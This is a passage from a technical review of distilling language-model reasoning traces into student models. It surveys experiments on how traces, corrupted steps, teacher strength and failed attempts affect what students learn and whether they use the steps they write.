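The first thousand examples added 8 points on GPQA-Diamond, which looks like elicitation. The remaining 499,000 added 11 more, with no sign of levelling off. Training on 17,000 examples had done little for Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems, but DeepSeek's student of the same size and family, trained on 800,000 samples, reached 50.4% on AIME 2024. Elicitation explains the quick gains of strong students well. A weaker student probably learns new methods from its teacher, but needs far more examples to do so.

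### How much of the gain comes from the traces?

A training example also contains the teacher's answer or action, and the student can learn from that alone. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* measures the effects of actions and traces separately. Its student, Qwen3.5-9B, completed 31.0% of the WebArena tasks before training on 2,322 successful task attempts by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Training on the teacher's actions alone raised this to 33.6%, and training on the actions with full traces raised it to 41.5%, so the traces account for about three quarters of the gain. Cutting each block of reasoning at 500 characters eliminated the whole gain, including the part due to the actions, and cutting at 250 left the student worse than before training. The fully trained student also improved on business software that didn't appear in its training data, going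 from 33.3% to 51.5% on the WorkArena benchmark. It seems to have learned general skills, such as filling in forms and reading tables, as well as how to use the particular sites in its training data.

On science questions the traces contributed less. In *NaturalThoughts*, a version of the Llama student trained on R1's final answers without the traces scored 34.0% on GPQA-Diamond, against 29.0% before training and 37.6% for a student trained on full traces. The answers alone therefore produced more than half of the gain, and that student's responses were 27 times shorter. But R1's final answers are often short worked solutions, so this student still saw some reasoning.

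### Which problems should the traces cover?

Harder problems make better training data, up to a point. *NaturalThoughts* estimated a question's difficulty by checking whether R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, a model that doesn't write long traces, gave different answers. The Llama student trained on 10,000 questions on which the two models disagreed averaged 47.6% over four benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for random questions and 45.8% for questions on which they agreed.

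Favouring traces that combined several strategies, such as checking a result or backtracking, raised the average to 47.3%. Sampling evenly across subjects, another way to make the traces more diverse, lowered it to 42.4%.

All these gains from selection are small compared with the gain from more data. Using ten times as many random examples raised the average to 50.3%. With 500,000 examples, selecting for disagreement did worse than choosing at random, but selecting for varied strategies still did about a point better.

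The subject matter of the problems made a larger difference. The same Llama student scored 82.2% on MATH-500 and 37.8% on GPQA-Diamond after training on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, compared with 67.5% and 42.5% after training on 100,000 random examples from NaturalThoughts. The researchers attribute the weaker mathematics results with NaturalThoughts to its questions, most of which don't resemble those in the mathematics benchmarks.

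### Can a teacher be too strong?

Some studies have reported a *capacity gap*, in which a small student learns less from a very strong teacher than from a weaker one. Kajitsuka and colleagues noticed that these studies compared distilled students only with each other, never with the same student before distillation. They repeated the experiments with six Qwen2.5 students of 0.5B to 32B parameters and five mathematics benchmarks. In most cases distillation made the student worse, whichever teacher it had.

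They leave the cause open, though students whose weights were updated fewer times lost less. The choice of problems may also have mattered. The original studies kept only problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved, and in one comparison the weaker teacher had just 3B parameters. This would have removed most of the hard problems, whereas Li and Cao's group selected hard ones.

For a fairer test, Kajitsuka and co-authors chose 15 puzzle-like tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average, and trained the students on every problem their teacher solved. Distillation now usually helped. When the teachers had 14B and 72B parameters, the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher in eight of the 11 tasks where distillation was effective, a sign of a capacity gap. The same sign appeared in only two of ten tasks when they compared a teacher that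 writes short traces with one that writes long ones.

Where the teachers' accuracy differed a lot, as in sorting words alphabetically, the stronger teacher's students did at least as well as the weaker teacher's, mainly because a stronger teacher solves more problems and so supplies more traces. Most of the results come from single training runs on small test sets, so the task counts are rough. Still, choosing the stronger teacher looks like a sensible default, as long as someone checks that the student improves at all.

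A teacher's strength has to be judged on the task the student is learning. In the web-agent experiment, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro completed fewer of the training tasks than Gemini 3 Pro on most sites. An 8B student scored 27.0% on WebArena when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts and 36.2% when trained on Gemini 3 Pro's.

The form of the visible text also matters. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a larger thinking budget, its traces did not get longer, and the 9B student trained on them scored 24.4%, well below its score before training. They suspect that the teacher reasoned more in private and showed only a condensed version.

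The smallest students gain less from a teacher's traces. On WebArena, the 9B student gained 10.5 points and the 4B student gained 11.1, but a 2B student gained only 6.1. On a harder set of multi-step office tasks, the 2B student scored zero both before and after training.

### Learning from failed attempts

The usual filter discards failed attempts, which also removes the problems that are hardest for the teacher. Keeping the failures unchanged is a poor alternative. In the web-agent study, the student completed 37.0% of the tasks when trained on all 2,999 of the teacher's attempts, compared with 41.5% when trained only on the successes.

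In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) instead repair failures while the teacher is generating traces. Their method, SPLICE, adds a tutor model that checks each finished attempt against the steps of a reference solution. If the attempt falls short, the tutor deletes everything after the last paragraph that made progress and adds a hint there, reworded to sound like the teacher's own thinking. The teacher then continues from the hint.

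The first hints may only name the next goal. If the teacher stays stuck, the tutor gives more specific hints and eventually carries out the missing step itself. Reasoning models often ignore text inserted into their traces, so for 200 tokens after a hint, the researchers also stop the teacher from ending its reasoning or writing words like "wait" and "actually", which it tends to use to dismiss hints.

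They ran this on 2,500 competition and olympiad problems with a 30B Qwen teacher and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main tutor. The teacher solved 768 problems unaided and another 1,362 with hints. The researchers then trained the same 4B student on different versions of the data:

| Training data | Traces | AIME 2024–2026 (%) | Mean proof score (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts | 2,500 | 60.6 | 0.97 |
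| Unaided successes only | 768 | 59.9 | 1.04 |
| SPLICE traces, defective ones removed | 2,009 | 64.4 | 1.15 |

Discarding the failures made little difference here, perhaps because it also removed more than two thirds of the data. Repairing them helped on both tests, although the AIME gain came from fewer than 30 additional correct answers out of 720, and the mean proof score was still poor, at 1.15 out of 7. The number of proofs that scored at least 6 rose from 20 to 41, out of 1,440 attempts.

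The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning from failures, because the repaired traces also contain knowledge from the tutor and from solutions written by people. But the hints changed how the student wrote as well as its scores. At difficult points, it began to write that it was changing direction, in the style of the hints, and its next words became less predictable. Neither change appeared in the student trained on unedited traces.

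## Do the steps in a training trace have to be correct?

Developers who discard wrong answers or repair failed attempts assume that student models learn more from correct steps. To test this, researchers damage traces, train a student on them, and compare it with a student trained on the originals. Some kinds of damage lower the student's performance surprisingly little. Several research groups have concluded that students mainly learn what reasoning looks like, which is a stronger claim than most of these experiments support.

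### One set of traces, damaged in different ways

Li and colleagues, whose 32B Qwen student had gained 40 points on AIME after training on 17,000 traces, made the widest range of comparisons. They took 4,618 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview that ended in correct answers and made several damaged versions of this set. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

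| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |

The paper prints 56.7 for the untrained student, but the four scores it lists average 54.2.

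For the wrong-answer version, the researchers used the same number of traces, all from problems QwQ had answered incorrectly. To remove keywords, they used GPT-4o-mini to find sentences containing phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again", then deleted those sentences. To shuffle or delete steps, they first used another model to divide each trace wherever QwQ backtracked, checked its work or changed direction. They didn't change the written solution that followed each trace, so even the student trained on traces with every step deleted was still trained on correct worked solutions.

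The small differences in the table are not reliable. Three of AIME's 30 problems account for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gap between correct traces and wrong-answer traces, and removing 20% of the keywords did slightly more harm than removing all of them. The large differences are clear. Student models kept most of their gain when the traces had wrong answers or missing keywords, but lost most or all of it when steps were out of order or missing.

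An intermediate case, in which the researchers deleted 67% of the steps, helps to explain why. The student trained on the remaining steps used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the untrained model and wrote nine times as much text, but it averaged 53.5%, no better than before training. So writing more and using words like "wait" more often aren't enough to raise a student's score.

But deleting steps also shortens the traces, and the student's responses became shorter as more steps were deleted. To rule out length as the cause, the researchers replaced steps with ones from other correct traces, which kept the length roughly the same. Average accuracy was 52.0% with two thirds of the steps replaced and 44.5% with all of them replaced. Each replacement step made sense on its own, but the student learned to refer to earlier steps that didn't exist, or to announce a "Case 2" without a "Case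 1". After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. This imitation was almost entirely superficial and didn't raise accuracy much.

Li and colleagues summarise their findings as "structure, not content, is what matters". But their "structure" includes whether each step follows from the ones before it, which is part of trace validity. If a student loses its gain when the steps no longer follow from one another, it must have been learning something about how they follow. The contrast between structure and content also depends on how many steps are altered. With only a third of the steps shuffled, deleted or replaced, students averaged between 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as students trained on traces with wrong answers.

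### Wrong answers, mostly right steps

A wrong final answer is a mild form of damage, because a single slip among hundreds of sound steps can cause it. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of damage on a larger scale. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained separate copies of several Qwen and Llama student models on the two sets.

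On mathematics benchmarks, the students trained only on wrong-answer traces kept 94.7% of the gain that correct traces produced. On general knowledge, science and coding, the two groups' averages were usually about a point apart. Adding wrong-answer traces also helped when correct ones were scarce. A 1.7B student trained on 512 correct traces averaged 20.4% in mathematics, and adding five times as many wrong ones raised this to 26.4%.

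The researchers also tested students on the problems they had trained on, where a student that had memorised wrong answers should do badly. The 4B student trained on wrong-answer traces gained 21.5 points, close to the 23.3 points gained by the one trained on correct traces. This suggests that the student had not memorised wrong answers, but a problem that the teacher failed several times may appear with several different wrong answers, so there may have been no single error to memorise.

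Who wrote a trace can matter more than whether its answer is right. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that traces from a stronger model, even with wrong final answers, can be better training data than correct human-written solutions. It attributes this to the stronger model's text being closer to what the student model was already likely to generate. That would also help explain why Li and colleagues' student model got worse after training on correct but conventional short solutions.

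Errors in a trace may still be harmful in some uses. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical models, found that distillation improved the answers but made the written steps less accurate, even in responses that ended correctly. The usual filter checks only answers, so it would keep those responses, and the next student model would be trained on their errors.

### Copying the style on purpose

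In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tried to reproduce the style of a reasoning model without using one to write the traces. They analysed 17,000 successful traces and found that these typically moved between stating the problem, exploring, checking and combining the results. Phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "what if" marked the changes. They then had GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, solve problems in this style, and kept about 18,000 traces with correct answers. For comparison, they collected the same number from R1.

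They also made one dataset by altering the GPT-4o traces to end in wrong answers, and another with R1's questions and answers but no traces. The table gives MATH-500 scores in percent.

| Training data | Llama 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o traces altered to end wrongly | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
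| GPT-4o traces with correct answers | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| R1 traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

The imitation traces did nearly as well as R1's for the two smaller students. But the wrong-answer versions kept only about 40% to 50% of the gain, far less than the 94.7% in Yu and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the wrong answers in Yu and colleagues' traces followed from the reasoning, whereas here the researchers added wrong endings to sound reasoning. Such examples may teach a student to ignore its trace when answering.

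Because the bodies of the altered traces were still correct, Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone improves reasoning. GPT-4o, which scored 75.4% on MATH-500, was also much better at math than the 3B student, so the student could have learned math from it as well as style.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, used far less data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten examples per benchmark, with 20 passes through them. The examples were ordinary step-by-step solutions rather than long traces with backtracking.

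| Ten training examples | Average over five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Solutions with steps out of order | 52.4 |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Solutions to a different problem | 46.7 |
| Final answers without steps | 8.3 |

The researchers reasonably conclude that most of the gain came from learning the expected format, since ten examples can't teach much mathematics. Repeating the experiment with different sets of correct examples gave similar scores. But content still mattered, since well-formed solutions to the wrong problem produced only about a third of the gain.

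The last row suggests that writing out steps probably helped the student reason much better, even if training taught it only the format. A student that learned to answer immediately scored 8.3%, while one that learned to write out steps scored 64.0%.

### Traces from a different problem

It is hard to measure exactly how much of a damaged trace is wrong when the trace is written in ordinary English. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore used mazes in *Beyond Semantics*, because a program can check every step. Their students were small models of about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch so they had no earlier knowledge. Each student had to find a path from start to goal on a 30-by-30 grid.

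The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each cell that it considers a score

$$f = g + h$$

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is an estimate of the number left, found by counting the rows and columns between the cell and the goal. The algorithm repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, closes it, and adds its open neighbours to the list of candidates, until it closes the goal. Each action becomes a line of the trace. If the start is (1,3) and the goal is (2,5), the line "create 1 4 c1 c2" adds the cell (1,4), one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal.

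The researchers trained one student on correct traces and another on *swapped* traces, where each maze came with its correct path but another maze's search trace. Each student was trained on 500,000 mazes. The training mazes were either "Wilson" mazes, which have no loops, or grids with randomly placed walls, which can have loops. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which the student gave a legal path to the goal.

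| Training mazes and text | Wilson | Depth-first (no loops) | Random walls | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Students trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as students trained on correct ones when tested on the kind of maze they had trained on. On unfamiliar kinds they usually did better, in one case by 33 points, although the traces they produced were never valid. Repeating the random-wall experiment with a different random seed gave similar results, and the students trained on irrelevant traces kept their lead after reinforcement learning.

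Some of this lead may arise because long searches are hard to write out without error. Across the five kinds of test maze, the random-wall student trained on correct traces wrote malformed text in 31% of its responses, compared with 4% for the one trained on swapped traces. Mixing correct and swapped traces in one training set gave lower accuracy than using either kind alone. The researchers infer that students benefit from consistency rather than correctness. Alternatively, a student may be able to learn either to use its trace or to ignore it, but have trouble when it can't tell which to do.

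Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in a later experiment with word problems, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained even smaller models on synthetic problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of organs per animal and animals per marsh. The training problems required up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems required 23. Always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

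| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From a different problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The student trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15, little better than always answering zero. Its average across the lengths seen in training was 82%, which resembles the maze result only because the short problems raised it. On long problems, where a student most needs its intermediate results, nearly all the accuracy above that baseline depended on training with relevant traces.

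The form of the answer may explain the difference between the two studies. The answer in the maze task is a list of moves, so a student model can work out part of the solution while writing it, but the answer to a word problem is a single number, which the model has to work out beforehand.

### Wrong steps in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested pretrained models on questions about a supplied passage. In one example, the model has to identify who else employed a man while he worked at a university from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace names the type of question ("during") and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked at a museum from 1964 to 1975. For the wrong traces, the researchers chose the wrong type and an irrelevant fact, but they paired every trace with the correct final answer.

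| Dataset and student | Answers only (%) | Correct traces (%) | Wrong traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on wrong traces beat training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. But training on answers alone beat both for both student models on bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, and for the 8B student on CoTemp, which asks about overlapping dates. Correct traces beat answers alone only on MARCO, a set of real search queries, where they also beat wrong traces.

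So this is weak evidence about whether steps need to be correct. A student that does just as well without any trace can answer directly from the passage, so errors in the trace probably wouldn't matter much. The traces were also only about 35 to 85 tokens long. The researchers limit their findings to this kind of question answering and to models of this size.

### Does the student learn only the form?

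The argument for form is roughly that if students improve after training on traces with bad content, they can't be learning from the content, so they must be learning the form. This conclusion could be false in several ways even if students do improve on such traces.

The student may already know the mathematics and need to learn only the format from the traces. Yang and colleagues trained other models on their ten correct examples, and most of the large gains came from Qwen students. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six benchmarks rose by about 23 points. DeepSeek-Math-7B went only from 9.9% to 10.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 3.6% to 11.2%, although fully trained versions of both scored over 37%.

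Yu and colleagues found something similar when they trained two models only on problems that the models could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. Both improved on benchmarks they hadn't trained on. Lippmann and Yang's 32B student scored 46.7% on AIME after training on GPT-4o's imitation traces. GPT-4o itself scored 16.7% when prompted to use the same style, so the student can't have copied that much skill from it.

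These results support the elicitation hypothesis, at least for strong students. The student may still depend heavily on the steps it writes after training, and a style of working that lets it use mathematics it already knows is a real improvement.

Partial damage is another reason for caution, because it can leave plenty to learn from. Randomising 70% of the digits sounds devastating. But suppose that a program replaces each digit, with probability 0.7, by a random digit from 0 to 9. The correct digit then appears with probability

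$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$$

and each of the nine wrong digits with probability 0.07. The imitation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match these. So wherever the student can work out what the digit should be, it will still consider the correct one about five times as likely as any other. If the program replaces every digit, all ten become equally likely and there is nothing left to learn.

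This fits the sudden drop in Li and colleagues' results, from 62.0% for a student trained with 70% of the digits randomised to 2.7% for one trained with all of them randomised. The second student did far worse than it had before training, so the random digits must have overridden arithmetic it could already do.

The word problems show the same pattern. With 10% shuffling, the student did as well as with correct traces, although none of its own traces passed the checker. But the checker rejects a trace for a single error, so a trace that fails can still contain most of the intermediate results the student needs. With 30% shuffling, accuracy on long problems fell sharply.

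The maze experiment doesn't have this weakness, since a swapped trace contains no information about the maze being solved, but results from models trained from scratch on one kind of puzzle may not apply well to larger models. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. It solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes after training on paths alone, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On the less familiar depth-first mazes, the scores were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%, respectively.

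The researchers describe the 8B student's results as largely consistent with the small models', but the effects of swapped traces look quite different. Compared with training on paths alone, swapped traces gave the small student a gain of more than 70 points and the 8B student essentially none. Correct traces gave the 8B student a gain of 21 points on depth-first mazes, but on open caves it did best when trained on paths alone.

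Irrelevant traces may have helped the small students because the extra tokens gave them more computation before the answer. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, and later tokens can use the internal results of earlier ones whatever the words mean. Another possibility is that swapped traces gave the students practice in how cells connect, since they are still real searches of real mazes. Training a student on meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these explanations, but the maze study did not include that comparison.

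Working space can't be the full explanation. Puduppully and colleagues also trained a student on swapped traces with exactly as many operations as the correct ones. That student had as much space as it needed but got only 19% of the 15-operation problems right.

The experiments suggest that a capable student can learn from traces with wrong answers, some wrong steps or no characteristic phrases. For long problems, though, the steps must be mostly relevant and follow from one another. None of the experiments shows a pretrained student learning to solve hard problems from traces whose content is entirely wrong.

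### Should anyone call these traces reasoning?

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University co-authored the maze, word-problem and question-answering studies, so they are not independent of one another. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw on these and other results to argue that terms such as "reasoning trace" and "thinking" mislead users and researchers, and that people should stop looking for meaning in the traces.

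They accept that writing the text improves a model's answers, but they object to reading it as an account of how the model reached them. Correct answers often follow invalid traces, they say, and training on nonsensical traces can work as well as training on valid ones. They also deny that a long trace is a sign of hard thinking. A student model trained on complicated mazes solved only five out of 100 grids with no walls, and it often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

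The group also worries about how traces affect readers. In one of its experiments, people who saw a trace or its summary were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw the answer alone. In another, Bhambri and colleagues trained student models on R1's raw traces, on summaries and explanations of them, and on the short verified traces from their question-answering study. Raw traces produced the best students in all but one case, and verified traces produced the worst. But when a hundred participants rated how well the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion, raw traces scored lowest, at 3.31 out of 5, and verified traces scored highest, at 4.86.

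Kambhampati and colleagues conclude from this that developers shouldn't sacrifice accuracy to make traces readable, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for sticking to one language. Anyone who needs to trust an answer should check the answer rather than the trace.

In place of reasoning, they suggest thinking of the text as a *prompt augmentation*, something added to a task *T* that makes the model more likely to solve it:

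$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + \text{added text}) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

The added text need not mean anything to a person. They call this idea speculative. Another problem is that the inequality also holds for a valid derivation that the model relies on. For example, writing "6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1" makes a correct sum more likely. So the formula describes what useful traces have in common, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular trace is reasoning.

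Yu and colleagues interpret similar evidence in nearly the opposite way. Their "behavioral hypothesis" is that students learn habits such as breaking a problem into parts, linking one step to the next and keeping a long derivation going. A trace can demonstrate these habits well even if it contains a wrong number. On this view, tolerance of factual errors shows that reasoning transfers and facts are secondary. But their experiments mostly use traces with wrong final answers, so they don't explain why swapped maze traces work.

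Li and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the position paper, which correctly cites them as evidence that students tolerate noise in the content of traces. In the same experiments, however, students lost most or all of their gain when the steps no longer followed from one another. If meaning were irrelevant to training, borrowed steps should have worked as well as the originals.

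Kambhampati and colleagues allow that some passages may happen to be interpretable, and claim only that readers can't rely on this. Puduppully and colleagues are more cautious in the later word-problem study. They note that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they never measured whether traces were faithful. Their evidence still justifies a warning against taking a trace at face value, but researchers have to test a particular model to find out whether it uses the steps it writes.

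## Does the trained student reason, or only write as if it does?

To find out whether a student uses the steps it writes, researchers have to examine the finished model. If its reasoning is functional, four things should be true:

1. The answer changes when someone changes the steps.
2. The student puts more effort into harder problems.
3. The skill carries over to unfamiliar problems.
4. When the student checks its work, it repairs real errors.

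A hypothetical student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces works through each problem to an answer, writes "wait, let me check", goes over its working again and always keeps its first answer. It gets 70 out of 100 problems right.

The check corrects none of the student's 30 wrong answers, and deleting it doesn't change the answers. But suppose a tester edits the working for 36 + 59 so that 6 and 9 make 16, and the student then answers 96. That would show that its answer depends on the working. The check is about as long for a trivial sum as for an olympiad problem, although the working may get longer when the problem is hard. On unfamiliar problems, the check will appear whether or not the student can solve them, so a tester has to count right answers.

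The imagined student reasons in one part of its trace and only imitates checking in another, and a reader can't tell which is which from its vocabulary. *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a study of self-reflection in language models, searched R1's output for words such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider", and "wait" made up about 97.2% of the hits. The same search would count the student as reflecting on every problem.

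### Does the answer depend on the steps?

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) compares the answers models give before and after reasoning. Distilled students changed their answer in 65% of cases on average, versus 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for full reasoning models. The students needed to write out their reasoning to do well, while the other models could often answer accurately without it.

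That is good evidence that the students need to write something, but weaker evidence that they use the content of what they write. A model that guesses blindly among four options and later settles on one will change its answer 75% of the time, regardless of why it settled. Training may also have made the students bad at answering immediately, since every example had a trace before the answer.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* tests whether a student model for medical questions picks an answer first and then writes a justification for it. The researchers cut off each trace after successive steps and measured the probability the student gave to each of the four options. A student that had already decided would favour its eventual answer early and stick with it. The distilled student didn't do this, so its traces weren't simply justifications for an answer it had already chosen.

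Both experiments track how the answer develops as the student writes. Editing a step would be a more direct test, but the result can be hard to interpret. If the student corrects the edited step, its answer stays the same even though it was reading its own steps.

### Does effort track difficulty?

People take longer to solve harder problems, and earlier research found that the length of a reasoning model's trace predicts how long they take. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether this still holds after distillation. The title's first idiom refers to someone who tries to copy how people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets how to walk normally.

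The researchers gave 14 models arithmetic problems, syllogisms, formal logic problems, comparisons between people, and questions about everyday situations. The models were R1, DeepSeek-V3, R1's six distilled students, and the six instruction-tuned models that the researchers used as the students' starting points. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote on a problem with the logarithm of the time people had taken to solve it.

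| Models | Correlation with human times | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9 |
| Six models before distillation | 0.53 | 85.7 |
| Six distilled students | 0.34 | 90.0 |

The students became more accurate, but their effort became less like people's. Hu and colleagues conclude that students copy the length of the teacher's reasoning without learning when to use it. They also report a "Linear Inflation Law", in which distillation makes a model's output about 2.44 times as long, however hard the problem is.

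The drop in correlation is real evidence of a problem, but the law can't explain it. If a student wrote 2.44 times as many tokens as its predecessor on every problem, then

$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log C + \log 2.44$$

where *C* is the predecessor's token count. Adding the same constant to every value leaves a correlation unchanged, so the students would still have scored 0.53. The researchers got 2.44 by fitting a line to six pairs of models, using each model's average tokens divided by its accuracy. That describes how the averages changed and says nothing about individual problems.

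The study also used mostly easy problems. Students and their predecessors both got about 98% of the arithmetic right, so much of the variation in length on those problems may come from how often a student rechecks its sums. In *Cognitive Flow*, Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025) found a similar weakness by another method. They labelled each step of a trace by its purpose, such as calculating or breaking down the problem, and counted how often one kind of step followed another. On mathematics questions from elementary to college level, R1's students could reproduce R1's pattern of steps under some conditions but diverged from it on simpler problems.

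Students do write longer traces when problems are much harder. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *First Try Matters* that Qwen3-8B, which they class as a distilled model, averaged 5,755 tokens on MATH-500, where it scored 97.4%, and 22,998 on AIME 2025, where it scored 70.8%. A student can therefore write about four times as much on competition problems as on easier ones and still be inconsistent about which of two simple sums needs more work.

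### Does the skill carry to unfamiliar problems?

The influential slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from experiments by Chu and colleagues in 2025. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) here means training by imitation, and RL is reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that as Chu and colleagues trained models by imitation, the models kept getting worse at unfamiliar versions of a card game and a navigation task. But those tasks were synthetic, and the survey also cites studies in which imitation did generalise, given long traces, good data and enough training.

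The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment in which students trained on mathematics improved little in other subjects. It gets the same result with the same short training, but a different one with longer training.

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied generalisation in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. They first tested whether the teacher must be able to solve the training problems. They had each teacher attempt every problem four times and assembled three sets of 25,000 problems: ones it always solved, ones it never solved, and a random selection. Students trained on the three sets reached almost the same accuracy. The researchers conclude that students learn a teacher's reasoning behaviour rather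 than its answers to particular problems.

That result is less surprising given that this method doesn't train the student on the teacher's solutions. A teacher that can't finish a problem may still be able to judge whether the next step is sensible. Plain imitation would train the student on the teacher's failed attempts, including their errors.

The paper's second finding is that students came close to their teacher's level when the two had the same origin, meaning that both derived from the same base model. The teacher might, for example, be a copy of the student that has had further reinforcement learning. The students came close on the English mathematics they had trained on, on Chinese mathematics, and on long problems made by chaining several together. They also came close in programming, though they had trained only on mathematics.

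Teachers that differed in origin from their students improved them mainly on the kind of problem used in training. Light-R1-14B was clearly better at mathematics than Polaris-7B, but a 7B student that shared Polaris's origin learned much more from Polaris. The student made almost no significant gain on the chained problems when Light-R1-14B was its teacher.

To investigate why, the researchers compared the 16 tokens to which each model gave the highest probability at each point. Teachers and students with the same origin had more overlap at the start, and their overlap rose during training. For the other pairs it stayed flat or fell. One explanation is that a same-origin teacher differs from its student by a fairly small adjustment, so correcting the student in one place also moves it toward the teacher in all others. The student then acquires the teacher's weaknesses too. One teacher was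 good at mathematics but worse than its student at science, and training with it lowered the student's science score below its starting level.

When a company trains a model on a rival's published traces, the teacher and student will almost always have different origins, so the gains might be narrow. But the company would be using plain imitation, which Li, Kong and colleagues didn't test in this way. The web-agent student, a Qwen model, did improve on unfamiliar business software after plain imitation of a Gemini teacher.

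### Which sentences come from the teacher?

A student facing a new problem might continue to write as its teacher would, or it might fall back on its old habits. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a way to tell. They had distilled students solve AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond problems, then split the responses into sentences. For each sentence they calculated the probability that three models would have given it at that point: the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. The probability of a sentence with *n* tokens is the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities,

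$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

which stops long sentences from scoring lower just because they are long. The researchers then sorted the sentences into four types. The probabilities below are invented to show how this works.

| Type of sentence | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: much likelier under the teacher than under the original student | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
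| Student: much likelier under the original student | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Shared: about equally likely under all three | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Boosted: similar in the first two, changed by distillation | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of sentences at each position in the responses. So the students kept writing like their teacher on new problems, and distillation also amplified habits they already had. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, in the analysis of the question and the plan for answering it.

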